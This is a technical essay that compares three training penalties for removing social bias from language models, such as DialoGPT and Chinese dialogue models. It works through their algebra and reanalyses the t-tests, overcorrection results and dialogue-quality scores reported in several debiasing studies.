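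Of the three penalties, only the log-probability penalty depends solely on the model's predictions. The last row is the most awkward for a geometric definition of bias. Subtracting the same vector from every output embedding lowers all scores by the same amount, so softmax gives the same probabilities, but the distance penalty more than doubles. This subtraction doesn't affect the projection penalty, but a different change does. Doubling the first coordinate of every output embedding and halving the first coordinate of h leaves all scores the same, while the projection penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses changes of coordinates of this kind to put hidden states and output embeddings into a shared space.

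The penalties also differ in the size of their gradients. At the starting point, the gradient with respect to h has length 2 for the log-probability penalty, 1 for the projection penalty and 0.72 for the distance penalty. The distance gradient is at right angles to h, so a small step turns the hidden state without shortening it. This gradient also gets weaker as h gets longer. The same penalty weight therefore has a different effect under each loss, and a fair comparison has to tune the weight separately for each one.

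### Several pairs

The three penalties combine several pairs differently. If every pair had the values from the starting point above, the log-probability penalty at "islam", which covers one pair, would be 1.0, and the distance penalty at "dangerous", which covers all five, would be 2.0. The projection penalty sums over bias directions, whose number depends on how similar the pairs' differences are.

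A hidden state that makes the log ratio zero for all five pairs must be at right angles to all five differences. A projection penalty on the full subspace would require the same, but the 50 per cent rule can leave some pairs almost untouched.

Suppose the embeddings of two word pairs differ by (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first direction covers 80 per cent of the variation, so the 50 per cent rule drops the second. For h = (0, 3, 1), the projection penalty is zero, but the log ratio of the second pair is 3, which makes one of its words about 20 times as probable as the other. This example is extreme because the differences between real pairs overlap, but it shows that the projection penalty can miss pairs whose difference vector is short or points in a different direction from the others.

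Keeping only the leading directions also has an advantage. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that a single word pair can correspond to several concepts at once, so equalising each pair exactly removes more than the difference between the social groups. Several pairs tend to share the leading directions, so these are more likely to reflect that difference and less likely to reflect unrelated meanings, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb.

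### Different positions in the sentence

So far h has been the same vector in all three formulas, but in practice the log-probability penalty uses the hidden state just before the target term, while the other two use the hidden state at the attribute term. Because the conditions apply to different vectors, a model can meet one of them perfectly and violate the others, even where the three are algebraically identical.

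I'd expect this difference in position to matter more than the differences in scale.

 

Qian and colleagues' loss avoids the problem because it covers every position. For pairs of equal length, reducing it to zero everywhere would also reduce the other two penalties to zero.

### The factor that no penalty contains

The chain rule of probability shows what each position contributes to a stereotype. For a target term t and an attribute term a, the probability of the phrase "t are a" is

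P(t are a) = P(t) · P(are | t) · P(a | t are)

where everything is also conditional on the earlier text. Each factor comes from a different hidden state:

| Prediction | Made after reading | Penalised directly by |
|---|---|---|
| P(t) | the text before t | log-probability penalty |
| P(are \| t) | t | none |
| P(a \| t are) | "are" | none |
| P(next word \| t are a) | a | distance and projection penalties, for the target terms |

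The third row shows the stereotype itself, which is how much more probable "dangerous" is after "Muslims are" than after "Christians are". None of the three penalties includes this probability. The version by Qian and colleagues applies at the right position, after "are", but compares only the gendered words there, not the attribute.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "Muslims" a probability of 0.002 and "Christians" 0.004. It follows either word with "are" 10 per cent of the time, and then continues with "dangerous" with probability 0.03 for Muslims and 0.005 for Christians. The stereotype makes "dangerous" 6 times as probable after "Muslims are" as after "Christians are", but the whole phrase is only 3 times as probable about Muslims, because the model mentions them half as often. If the log-probability penalty works perfectly and moves both group words to 0.003, the ratio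 for the whole phrase rises to 6, although the stereotype has not changed. If the model had initially mentioned Muslims twice as often as Christians, the same correction would have lowered the ratio from 12 to 6.

The bias test of Barikeri and colleagues compares the perplexity of whole phrases such as "jews are greedy" and "christians are greedy". Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so the score reflects more than the association between the group and the attribute. A penalty can therefore improve or worsen the score without affecting that association.

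The ordinary language-modelling loss acts on the missing factor, but in the wrong direction. Barikeri and colleagues train the penalised models on phrases that annotators had marked as stereotyped. Whenever "dangerous" follows "Muslims are" in these phrases, minimising the language-modelling loss makes that word more probable. Counterfactual augmentation has the same drawback, but it is the only one of the four methods they tested that also directly raises the other side of the ratio.

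### What the released code confirms

Barikeri's code repository for these experiments, *debias_transformers*, gives the commands for each method, which match the published formulas in the details they show. The three penalties are separate options ("EqualisingLoss", "Cosine" and "HardDe"), and all three run on the small DialoGPT model with output embeddings. The equalising loss uses the target pairs of each sentence, consistent with the formula's restriction to pairs that contain the term at hand.

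The commands do not show which position's output each loss uses. A causal model's output at a word is its prediction of the next word, so to act on the prediction of "Muslims", the code has to read the output one position earlier. If it read the output at "Muslims", the penalty would make the two groups' terms equally likely to follow "Muslims". The chain-rule argument follows the paper's description that the model should give both terms equal probability where either occurs.

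When words span several tokens and e₁ and e₂ are averages over those tokens, the algebra above still relates the penalties to one another, but h · (e₁ − e₂) is no longer the log ratio of the two words' probabilities.

### What shared weights may still change

A penalty can change probabilities that do not appear in it, because the model uses the same weights at every position. For example, the loss of Qian and colleagues changed the probabilities of occupations given a gendered word. The size of such a change depends on which weights the model shares.

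The most direct route is through the embeddings, in models that use the same table for input and output (weight tying). If the log-probability penalty makes one gradient step of size 0.1 on the two embeddings from the worked example's starting point, "she" moves to (−0.95, 1.9) and "he" to (0.95, 2.1). The log ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.75, and the distance between the vectors falls from 2 to 1.91. If the table is tied, the two words also become slightly more similar as inputs. But the embeddings approach each other only along h, and the part of their difference that later layers use to predict an occupation may lie in another direction.

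For the distance and projection penalties, the route runs through the attribute term. Write h₁ and h₂ for the hidden states after "Muslims are" and "Christians are", and Z₁ and Z₂ for the corresponding softmax sums. The missing factor is then

log [ P(a | t₁ are) / P(a | t₂ are) ] = (h₁ − h₂) · e_a − log (Z₁ / Z₂)

This time there are two hidden states and one output embedding, so the softmax sums do not cancel. The two penalties can change the input embedding of "dangerous", since the hidden state after that word depends on it. If the input and output embeddings are tied, this is also e_a, the output embedding in the formula. If training removes the part of e_a that distinguishes Muslims from Christians, and h₁ − h₂ points partly in that direction, the stereotype weakens. Training could equally well leave e_a unchanged and adjust the layers above it.

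DialoGPT can use both routes because it is built on GPT-2, which ties its embeddings, meaning that input and output share one table. Many larger models cannot, because they keep separate tables. According to Lopardo and colleagues, these include Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters, while the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion have tied embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that tying remains standard in many small and medium-sized models, such as Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. With separate tables, moving a word's output embedding does not move its input embedding, and the two are not very similar to begin with. In the untied version of OLMo-1B, their average cosine similarity was 0.57 even after Lopardo and colleagues had fitted the best linear map from one table to the other.

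That leaves the layers in between, which every model shares across positions. To make the hidden state after "dangerous" neutral between the groups, training could change these layers so that they carry less information forward from the word "Muslims". This would probably affect the prediction after "Muslims are" too. Training could also produce a narrow rule that applies only once a listed attribute term has appeared, which would reduce the penalty just as much but leave the stereotype unchanged. The formulas and the chain rule don't determine which of these happens.

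### Losses that do contain it

Other losses act on the missing factor directly. For left-to-right models, Lan and colleagues reorder their paired prompts so that the group term comes before the predicted word. If their loss reaches zero, every word in the vocabulary, including "dangerous", is equally probable for both groups in that context. A single word has little influence on such a loss, though. With the invented probabilities of 0.03 and 0.005, "dangerous" adds only about 0.005 to the divergence.

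*BiasEdit* holds the group fixed and compares two attributes. Its debiasing loss pushes the model to give a sentence the same probability whether it contains a stereotyped word, such as "soft", or its counterpart, "determined". Both words follow the same context, so the softmax sums cancel again, and the two words are equally probable at that position when h · (e_soft − e_determined) = 0. This is the log-probability penalty with attribute terms in place of target terms.

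Barikeri's repository also contains a data augmentation version of this idea, which swaps the attribute instead of the group. The accompanying test compares phrases about Jews that contain a stereotyped attribute with ones that contain its opposite. Since the group is the same on both sides, how often the model mentions Jews no longer affects the comparison.

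## The three penalties tested side by side on a dialogue model

Which penalty works best depends largely on how training changes the weights that all positions share, so it cannot be determined from the formulas alone. Barikeri and colleagues compared all three penalties, along with a simple form of counterfactual data augmentation, on the small version of DialoGPT, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on 147 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies, after filtering out offensive phrases with a large blocklist. Barikeri and colleagues therefore expected it to be less biased than a general-purpose model.

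### Stereotypes from Reddit

The RedditBias dataset covers five types of bias: against Jews and Muslims (each compared with Christians), Black people (compared with white people), women, and LGBTQ people. The researchers searched more than three years of Reddit comments for phrases such as "jews are" together with a listed stereotype. They kept comments of fewer than 150 characters, and from each they also extracted a phrase containing the target term and up to seven tokens on either side. A phrase can express a stereotype even if the full comment does not. For example, "He just thinks all blacks are criminals" criticises someone else's opinion, but its last four words express a stereotype.

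Three annotators divided the material and marked each comment and phrase as biased or not. Under their guidelines, sarcasm counted as biased, while questions and restatements of other people's views counted as unbiased. A fourth person relabelled 100 comments to check agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 for comments and 0.67 for phrases, so a different annotator would probably have chosen quite a few different labels.

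This left between 1,189 and 2,026 biased phrases for each type. Most types have about 720 phrases for training and 235 each for validation and testing. Gender has 1,521 training phrases, but its test set is no larger than the others.

The list of racial stereotypes includes "crash", "grief" and "divorce", which are unpleasant words rather than stereotypes of Black people. On the list for LGBTQ people, "queer" is both a target term and a stereotype, so the distance penalty also applies where the word simply names the group.

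### A t-test on perplexities

Barikeri and colleagues test for bias by comparing the model's perplexity on each test phrase with its perplexity on a counterpart about the dominant group. Let d_i be the perplexity of the i-th original phrase minus that of its counterpart. With n pairs, a mean difference d̄ and a standard deviation s, the t-value is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

This is the paired form of the test. The paper does not name the form, but it describes the two sets of scores as ordered and corresponding. A negative t means that the model assigns higher probability to the stereotyped phrases on average. With about 240 pairs, a t-value beyond roughly ±1.97 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

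Perplexity varies widely between phrases. Zhao and colleagues reported some of DialoGPT's perplexities for sentences from Reddit. A sentence about who is more likely to commit violent crimes had a perplexity of 159.7 with "Blacks" and 196.6 with "Whites". A sentence about poverty and murder had a perplexity of 1,104.7 with "blacks" and 622.7 with "whites". The differences are −37 and +482, so one unusual sentence can outweigh a dozen ordinary ones. To limit this, Barikeri and colleagues dropped every pair in which either perplexity was more than three standard deviations from the mean.

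The swap can also change more than which group the sentence mentions. The list pairs "gays" with "straight" and "bisexuals" with "monosexuals". "Straight are" is ungrammatical and "monosexuals" is a very rare word, so the model will assign these counterparts low probability regardless of what it associates with straight people.

### Results for the religious biases

Before any debiasing, only the two religious biases were significant, and both were stereotypical. The gender bias was stereotypical but not significant. For race and sexual orientation, the model had a slight but non-significant preference for the phrases about the dominant group. Barikeri and colleagues think that racist and homophobic stereotypes mostly come with openly offensive words, which the blocklist caught, whereas religious stereotypes are often subtler, such as the association between Jews and violins.

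They then fine-tuned a separate copy of DialoGPT for each method and each type of bias, for two epochs. For the penalties, they searched 54 combinations of batch size, gradient accumulation and loss weights on the validation phrases. They describe no such search for augmentation.

| | Jews and Christians | Muslims and Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | significant | significant |
| Log-probability penalty | weaker, still significant | not significant |
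| Distance penalty | not significant | weaker, still significant |
| Projection penalty | not significant | not significant |
| Augmentation | not significant | not significant |

Augmentation thus did as well as the best penalty with less tuning, although it trained on twice as many phrases. Unlike the other penalties, the log-probability penalty drastically raised perplexity on 6,000 ordinary Reddit utterances, possibly because all three used the same range of weights. In the previous section's worked example, the log-probability penalty had the largest gradient for a given weight, nearly three times that of the distance penalty. If real hidden states behave similarly, it was in effect the strongest of the three.

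### Overcorrection

DialoGPT had no significant bias on race, gender or sexual orientation before debiasing, and all four methods tended to introduce a bias opposite to the stereotype. The debiased models associated "criminal" with "caucasian", "nurse" with "father" and "sinful" with "heterosexual", and in a few cases the reversed bias was significant. Barikeri and colleagues conclude that developers must measure bias before and after debiasing. They also warn that someone could use the same methods to make a model more biased on purpose.

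One cause may be that the test, unlike the penalties, measures the probability of the whole phrase. Suppose a model mentions Black people twice as often as white people in some context, but continues with "are criminals" half as often after mentioning Black people as after mentioning white people. Both versions of the phrase are equally probable, so the test shows no bias. If the log-probability penalty equalises how often the model mentions the two groups, the phrase about white people becomes twice as probable as the other. The test then shows a bias against white people, even though the penalty worked exactly as intended.

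Augmentation may also overcorrect because the list pairs four terms ("gay", "gays", "lesbian" and "lesbians") with the single word "straight", and three more with "heterosexual". After the swap, "straight" occurs in as many stereotyped phrases as the four terms combined, so the model may learn to associate the stereotypes more strongly with "straight" than with any one of the four. The religious lists have the same problem on a smaller scale, since both "muslim" and "islamic" become "christian".

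### Why "not significant" does not mean "no bias"

A t-value depends on the number of phrases as well as the size of the bias. With 236 pairs, the mean difference has to exceed about 0.13 standard deviations to be significant, and the test would miss a true difference of exactly that size about half the time. Even a t-value of 0.5, which might seem to show that there is no bias, is compatible with a true difference anywhere between −0.10 and 0.16 standard deviations. To show that a bias is gone, one would have to decide in advance how small a difference is harmless and then show that the whole range lies within that limit.

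Judging a method by whether a bias changes from significant to not significant is also misleading. If one penalty takes t from −4 to −2.1 and another takes it from −2.1 to −1.8, only the second removes the bias by this standard, although the first changes t far more. A sensible test would compare the models directly, by subtracting each phrase's difference d_i after training from its value before training and testing whether the average change is zero. Barikeri and colleagues describe only tests on one model at a time. The log-probability and distance penalties each reduced both religious biases, so they may have been almost as effective as projection.

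Several other things make the t-values look more precise than they are:

- Five types of bias and five models (the original and four debiased ones) give 25 tests. Even if no model had any bias, about one test would come out significant by chance.
- The phrases are not independent. They come from a limited number of search terms, and the Muslim–Christian pairs use only five pairs of words. If the model happens to prefer one of these words for an unrelated reason, the same preference counts many times over.
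- The t-test reflects the choice of phrases but not the randomness of training. With 720 phrases and two epochs, the model receives between about 11 and 360 updates, depending on the batch settings. A different order of phrases could change the result noticeably, and Barikeri and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The training and test phrases also come from the same searches, so the test does not show whether the correction works for stereotypes worded differently.

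### Dialogue ability, and two runs that probably failed

To find out whether debiasing damaged the model, Barikeri and colleagues fine-tuned every version on two dialogue tasks for one epoch. The first is dialogue state tracking, the task in which the model decides whether the user has asked for a given booking detail. The original model had an F1 score of 94.44. (F1 combines precision, the share of yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of requested details that the model finds.)

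| F1 on dialogue state tracking | Jews and Christians | Muslims and Christians | Race | Gender | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 94.02 | 94.46 | 68.70 | 94.11 | 94.28 |
| Distance | 94.55 | 94.59 | 91.05 | 68.80 | 94.61 |
| Projection | 94.17 | 88.13 | 94.38 | 94.04 | 94.69 |
| Augmentation | 94.60 | 94.81 | 94.62 | 94.64 | 94.59 |

Most scores are within half a point of the original. The two scores below 70 belong to the log-probability model on race and the distance model on gender. Their accuracy was 52.44 and 53.14 per cent respectively, only slightly better than chance, which suggests something other than severe damage.

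Consider a classifier that always answers yes, on a test where a share p of the correct answers are yes. Its accuracy is p. Its precision is also p and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

For p = 0.5244 this gives 0.688, and the log-probability model scored 0.687. The distance model fits slightly less well, because an accuracy of 0.5314 would imply an F1 of 0.694 and it scored 0.688. But it need not have answered yes every time. If p is 0.5242, as Zhao and colleagues' failed run with the distance penalty on age suggests, the log-probability model for race answered yes more than 99 per cent of the time and the distance model for gender about 98 per cent.

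Three models with different penalties and different biases ended up with nearly the same scores. This would be expected if all three fine-tuning runs had failed and the classifier had ended up giving the same answer to every input, but it would be a strange coincidence if each penalty had damaged the model by a different amount. The example commands in Barikeri's repository start one fine-tuning run per debiased model, with no repeats, so there was no second run to compare. Barikeri and colleagues note that the two drops need further investigation.

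The penalties might still have made such failures more likely. The two studies include 25 penalised models, 15 augmented ones and two originals, and all three failures were penalised models. If all 42 models were equally likely to fail, all three failures would be penalised models about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence either way. Fine-tuning each affected model again with a few different random seeds would test this possibility with little compute.

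The drop for projection on the Muslim–Christian bias is different because the model was clearly still doing the task. Accuracy fell from 94.13 to 87.61 per cent, so the error rate more than doubled. Barikeri and colleagues do not list this drop among the exceptions, and they conclude that projection preserves conversational ability. That conclusion is too favourable unless a repeated run gives a better score, because this is one of only two models in which projection removed a significant bias.

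The other task is writing a reply to a Reddit conversation. Barikeri and colleagues scored the replies with BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words the model's replies share with human ones. The original model scored 1.58 out of 100, and the log-probability model for race, which had failed at state tracking, scored 1.54. This is some evidence that its language ability was intact, but BLEU can't detect much damage when almost none of the generated text matches the human replies to begin with.

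Both tasks also involve retraining the whole model before testing it, so it may relearn what the penalty damaged. That may be why the log-probability penalty raised perplexity so much without harming most of the task scores. Retraining could also bring back some of the bias, but Barikeri and colleagues did not measure bias again afterwards.

### The same penalties on Chinese models

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CHBias*, repeated the comparison in Chinese with all three penalties. They collected posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, to cover bias about gender, sexual orientation, age and appearance. Three annotators labelled the posts, and the dataset includes only those on which they agreed. Each category has 800 biased posts for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They tested the penalties on CDial-GPT, which has 104 million parameters, and the 300-million-parameter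 version of EVA2.0. Besides augmenting the data by swapping groups, they tried swapping attributes, such as "ugly" with "beautiful".

These are the t-values after two epochs of training:

| | Gender | Orientation | Age | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CDial-GPT** | −2.51 | 4.28 | 2.74 | −0.94 |
| Log-probability | −0.93 | 1.31 | −2.39 | 0.40 |
| Distance | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Projection | −2.12 | −6.10 | −0.63 | 1.27 |
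| Group swap | −0.22 | 0.11 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Attribute swap | −1.74 | 0.65 | −0.43 | −0.55 |
| **EVA2.0** | 1.48 | 3.04 | −2.30 | 3.28 |
| Log-probability | −0.89 | 1.09 | −0.18 | 2.55 |
| Distance | −0.54 | 0.77 | −1.20 | 1.43 |
| Projection | 1.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | −2.59 |
| Group swap | 0.37 | −0.79 | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| Attribute swap | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Six of the eight original biases were significant. The distance penalty and both kinds of augmentation brought all six below the significance threshold, while the log-probability penalty did so for four and the projection penalty for three. Projection was the best penalty on DialoGPT but the worst here, with an average absolute t-value of 1.82, compared with 0.65 for the distance penalty and 0.28 for the group swap. The ranking of the penalties therefore differs between the two studies, and only augmentation did well in both.

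The projection penalty also gave the clearest case of overcorrection in either study, taking the orientation bias in CDial-GPT from 4.28 to −6.10. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this penalty can turn a bias against one group into a bias against the other. The log-probability penalty reversed the age bias, from 2.74 to −2.39. Zhao and colleagues do not state which sign stands for the stereotype. If they kept the convention of the Reddit study, where negative values are stereotypical, the original model was biased towards applying the stereotypes to straight people, and the projection penalty created the bias against gay people that it was meant to remove.

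Each t-value in their table has a margin, such as ±0.18 for −6.10. They do not explain what the margins represent, and they mark the question about error bars in the paper's checklist as not applicable. If the margins came from repeated runs, they would be remarkably small for models fine-tuned on 800 posts.

Three students also judged whether the models' replies to 100 test sentences were biased. They rated 21 per cent of the original CDial-GPT's replies as biased. The average over the four versions of each method was 21 per cent for projection, 19 for the log-probability penalty, 17 for the distance penalty and 16 for the group swap. The t-tests gave the same order, which is encouraging, but with 100 replies per model, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. The 100 sentences also seem to cover all four biases together, since the original model has the same score in every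 column. If so, a model debiased for gender was replying mostly to sentences about other biases.

Dialogue quality fell more than in the Reddit study. CDial-GPT's BLEU-4 score dropped from 1.15 to between 0.65 and 0.98 with the penalties, and to between 0.39 and 0.69 with the group swap. For EVA2.0, projection did the most damage, lowering the score from 4.31 to about 2.7 for three of the four biases, while the group swap lowered it to about 3.8. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write that debiasing had no significant effect on dialogue performance. They mention no further fine-tuning on the dialogue tasks before these tests, so the models may have had no chance to recover. The group swap also doubles the training text, which adds updates on hostile Weibo posts and could explain why it lowered the smaller model's score so much.

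### Penalties for more than two groups

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues, largely the same team, tested a log-probability penalty for several groups on the small DialoGPT model, alongside the distance version described earlier. Their data contain the same number of biased test phrases for each group, and the team rewrote every phrase for all the groups. For example, each of the 240 test phrases on race has a Black, a white, an Asian and a Latino version. The team trained for six epochs instead of two.

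Where a target term occurs, their log-probability penalty is

L_LMD = (1/|M_t|) Σ_i JSD(P_i ‖ U)

Here P_i contains the probabilities of the corresponding words for the m groups, such as "christian", "buddhist", "hindu" and "jew", and U gives each group a probability of 1/m. M_t is the set of these word groups that the penalty covers. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when all the groups are equally probable. With two groups, it is a much weaker penalty than the absolute log ratio. If one word is four times as probable as the other, the log ratio is 1.39 and the divergence is 0.05. At that ratio, the divergence's gradient with respect to the log ratio is about a sixteenth as large, and it falls to zero as the two probabilities become equal.

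The formula for the distance penalty is

L_ADD = Σ_(t₁,…,t_m) Σ_(i≠j) | cos(t_i, a) − cos(t_j, a) |

If four groups have cosines of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.22 with the hidden state after the stereotype, the six pairwise differences add up to 0.24. The formula counts each pair in both orders, which doubles the sum to 0.48. Because this penalty sums over pairs, adding groups also strengthens it at a given weight.

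### When overall bias falls and pairwise bias rises

Zhao and colleagues measure bias with the F-statistic for all the groups together and the average absolute t-value across pairs of groups, and the two measures often disagree. On race, the log-probability penalty reduced F from 1.65 to 0.83 but raised the average t-value from 1.71 to 2.64. On gender, it reduced F from 2.46 to a seemingly near-perfect 0.08 but raised the t-value between women and men from 0.91 to 3.39.

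The denominator of F is the variation within each group, which is mostly due to some phrases being much harder to predict than others, whereas a paired t-test removes that variation by comparing versions of the same phrase. The published t-values must be paired. If they were unpaired and used the same pooled variance, the average of their squares would equal F when group sizes are equal. For the log-probability penalty on race, that average is 8.2, about ten times the reported F.

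F can therefore fall even if the gaps between groups do not narrow. If a penalty makes the model worse at predicting text, perplexities become larger and more spread out, which increases the denominator and lowers F. The log-probability penalty raised perplexity drastically in the earlier DialoGPT experiment. Zhao and colleagues do not report perplexity, so it is unclear how much of the drop in F comes from worse text prediction.

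Overcorrection, their explanation for the higher t-values, fits only some of the results for the six pairs of racial groups:

| t-value | Original | Log-probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black–white | 1.77 | 3.12 | 1.68 |
| Black–Asian | 2.19 | −0.89 | −1.00 |
| White–Asian | 2.15 | −1.79 | −1.00 |
| Black–Latino | 1.92 | 4.47 | −0.73 |
| White–Latino | 1.32 | 2.71 | −0.93 |
| Asian–Latino | −0.93 | 2.90 | 1.00 |

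With the log-probability penalty, the sign of the t-value changed for the three pairs that include Asians. For the other three, the original difference grew in the same direction, so the penalty did not overcorrect them. Differences by sexual orientation also grew in their original direction with the distance penalty. The t-value went from −1.37 to −4.48 between heterosexual and homosexual people, and from 1.39 to 4.31 between homosexual and bisexual people.

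The distance column of the table has another peculiarity: all three pairs with Asians have a t-value of exactly 1.00 or −1.00. A single extreme phrase would produce this. Suppose that one phrase has a perplexity higher by D in its Asian version, and that all other differences are negligible. The mean difference is D/n, the standard deviation is D/√n, and the standard error is therefore also D/n. So t is 1, however large D is. The signs fit as well, if each value is the first group minus the second. The F-statistic for this model is 1.00, which is also what a single extreme phrase would give. (An F near 1 is not unusual in itself, since it is about what one would expect without any bias.)

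If this explanation is right, the distance penalty's apparent success on race is weak evidence about the other 239 phrases, because one outlier has hidden their differences. Barikeri and colleagues removed outliers before testing, but Zhao and colleagues do not mention doing so.

### Groups left out of training

Debiasing for two groups can also affect groups that the penalty never mentions. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained one set of models on two groups and another on three or four, and then measured bias across these and some new groups: Native Hawaiians and American Indians for race, Muslims and atheists for religion, and asexual people for sexual orientation. The F-statistics across all the groups were:

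| | Race | Religion | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.54 | 4.28 | 0.83 |
| Log-probability, two groups | 9.20 | 5.06 | 9.06 |
| Log-probability, several groups | 3.24 | 3.17 | 0.39 |
| Distance, two groups | 4.61 | 3.91 | 4.29 |
| Distance, several groups | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Group swap, two groups | 2.21 | 3.44 | 0.78 |
| Group swap, several groups | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.43 |

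Training with the log-probability penalty on two groups made all three scores worse, doubling the race score and raising the orientation score more than tenfold. Training on several groups improved every score in the table. Zhao and colleagues explain that equalising two groups can widen the gaps between others. The penalty depends only on the ratio between the two words' probabilities, so both words can become much more or much less probable than "asian" or "latino" without increasing it. The language-modelling loss should prevent this, but it had at most a thousandth of the penalty's weight in these experiments.

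The largest change was between Native Hawaiians and American Indians, two groups absent from training, whose t-value rose from 1.68 to 9.62. This may be because the word lists include "American" as a term for white people, so the penalty for Black and white people changes how the model predicts "American", and with it "American Indian", but not "Native Hawaiian". For Muslims and atheists, whose names share no words with those of the training groups, the t-value only went from −4.09 to −5.42.

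The comparison is not entirely fair to the pairwise log-probability penalty. The version for several groups also replaces the absolute log ratio with the gentler divergence and trains on phrases about more groups, so its advantage may not come only from covering more groups. Augmentation allows a cleaner comparison because its two versions differ only in the number of groups and the amount of text. Augmentation also did better with several groups, but its pairwise version did no harm.

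In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) also found that reducing one type of bias frequently increased others or made the model less coherent. They tested four methods on ten models with between one and seven billion parameters. Two methods subtract a bias direction from the hidden states while the model runs, one edits the weights and one adds instructions to the prompt. Each intervention targeted gender, race, religion or profession bias, and they measured all four with StereoSet. None of these methods is a training penalty, and the religion part of the test has only 78 examples, so a single one changes the score by more than a point. Still, the finding casts doubt on a suggestion by Barikeri and colleagues that developers could apply projection or augmentation several times to remove several biases without harming dialogue performance. Barikeri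 and colleagues did not test this, as they debiased each copy of DialoGPT for only one type of bias.

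## When paired terms should not be treated alike

All three penalties rest on the same argument, which has three premises:

1. The two words of a pair differ only in the group they name.
2. An unbiased model would treat the two words alike in every context where the penalty applies.
3. The listed words capture the bias.

If these premises are all true, any difference in how a model treats the two words is bias, and removing the differences removes the bias. Barikeri and colleagues state the second premise explicitly for the log-probability penalty, saying that an unbiased model should give both words the same probability wherever either occurs. None of the premises is strictly true, but this may not matter much, because the language-modelling loss counteracts the penalty wherever a difference helps to predict text. How much damage is done depends on the penalty and the context.

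### Contexts that call for a difference

In legal English, to "grandfather" something is to exempt it from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a language model should therefore assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation". Qian and colleagues' loss affects this prediction because it covers every position. Suppose that "grandfather" follows "Congress voted to" 0.5 per cent of the time and "grandmother" never does. With 223 pairs and a penalty weight of 1, the ideal model evens out any gap below 0.9 percentage points, so it gives each word a probability of 0.25 per cent. The loss removes such gaps whether or not they are related to stereotypes.

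The distance and projection penalties don't apply to this prediction, since they act only at attribute terms. Barikeri and colleagues' log-probability penalty doesn't cover "grandfather" either, but their list pairs "hostess" with "host". Where the training text continues "she offered to" with "host", the penalty pushes the model to make "hostess" equally likely, as in "she offered to hostess a party".

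After "The patient is pregnant, and", a model should strongly prefer "she" to "he", even though some transgender men become pregnant. The loss of Qian and colleagues does little harm here, because "she" and "he" are so common that the ideal model narrows the gap between them by only 0.9 points. The later version puts its full weight on this one pair and pushes the two pronouns towards equal probability. The distance penalty interferes only if someone has listed "pregnant" as an attribute term. A projection penalty on the embedding table interferes if "pregnant" counts as neutral, as any word not marked as gendered does by default in Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure. They also mention that "nursing" is gender-neutral as a profession but not when it means nursing a baby, and a penalty triggered by the word "nurse" does not distinguish the two meanings.

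Earlier words can also determine the pronoun's gender, as in "My sister is a nurse, and she". The later log-probability penalty applies directly to the pronoun and doesn't take "sister" into account. The other two apply one step after "nurse", where they push the model to drop information about her gender temporarily. This probably does little harm, because the next token is usually a comma or a full stop, and a transformer can still attend to "sister" when it predicts the pronoun.

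All three penalties can treat facts about religion as stereotypes. Barikeri and colleagues' list of stereotypes includes "hijab" and "headscarves" for Muslims and "circumcision" for Jews. At "hijab", the distance penalty pushes the hidden state to be equally close to "muslim" and "christian", and the projection penalty shrinks the component that separates them. After "Women who wear a hijab are mostly", the log-probability penalty pushes the probabilities of the two religions to be equal.

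A test question in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model may need to associate hijabs with Islam. A clothing store forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads, and the model has to choose which item the store might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice within reason, so the answer is the cap. A model that links hijabs no more closely to Islam than to Christianity has lost the fact it needs to answer correctly.

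Other legal facts involve no listed stereotype. For example, the draft in the United States applies to men and not to women. Only the log-probability penalty interferes with a sentence about this, and the version by Qian and colleagues would again leave most of the difference between "men" and "women" in place because both words are so common.

### Softer and context-aware penalties

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed their soft method partly for words like "grandfather", which has a sense that "grandmother" lacks (to exempt from a new rule). The equivalent in training is a smaller penalty weight, but this weakens the penalty for every pair, including pairs where the difference is a stereotype.

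A context-aware penalty is more selective. Let r be the log ratio of the two words' probabilities. A parity penalty is |r|, and a more general one is

w(c) · | r − r*(c) |

where c is the preceding text, w(c) determines whether and how strongly the penalty applies, and r*(c) is the right value in that context. Wang and Demberg's filter sets w to zero if the earlier words include a gendered one, and keeps r* at zero. This takes care of the nurse's sister. It does nothing for "pregnant" unless someone adds that word to the list, nor for "grandfather" as a verb if an earlier word happens to be on the list of stereotypes. According to Shrestha and Srinivasan, a 2023 method by Woo and colleagues likewise penalises gender bias in stereotyped sentences while preserving the model's language in others.

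Word lists can only approximate w(c), because whether a difference is legitimate depends on what the sentence means. The labelled prompt pairs in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* approximate it more closely, but labelling every position in a training corpus this way would be impractical.

### Pairs that differ in more than the group

Few pairs satisfy the first premise exactly. The pair "Arabs" and "americans" is meant to separate Muslims from Christians, but the words differ in ethnicity and nationality, and neither names a religion. "Lesbian" specifies a gender as well as an orientation, but "straight" does not, and it also describes lines and roads. "Black" and "white" are also colours. Barikeri and colleagues train on phrases about people, so the colour meanings rarely come up, but the model uses the same output embeddings in other contexts, such as predicting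 "the White House".

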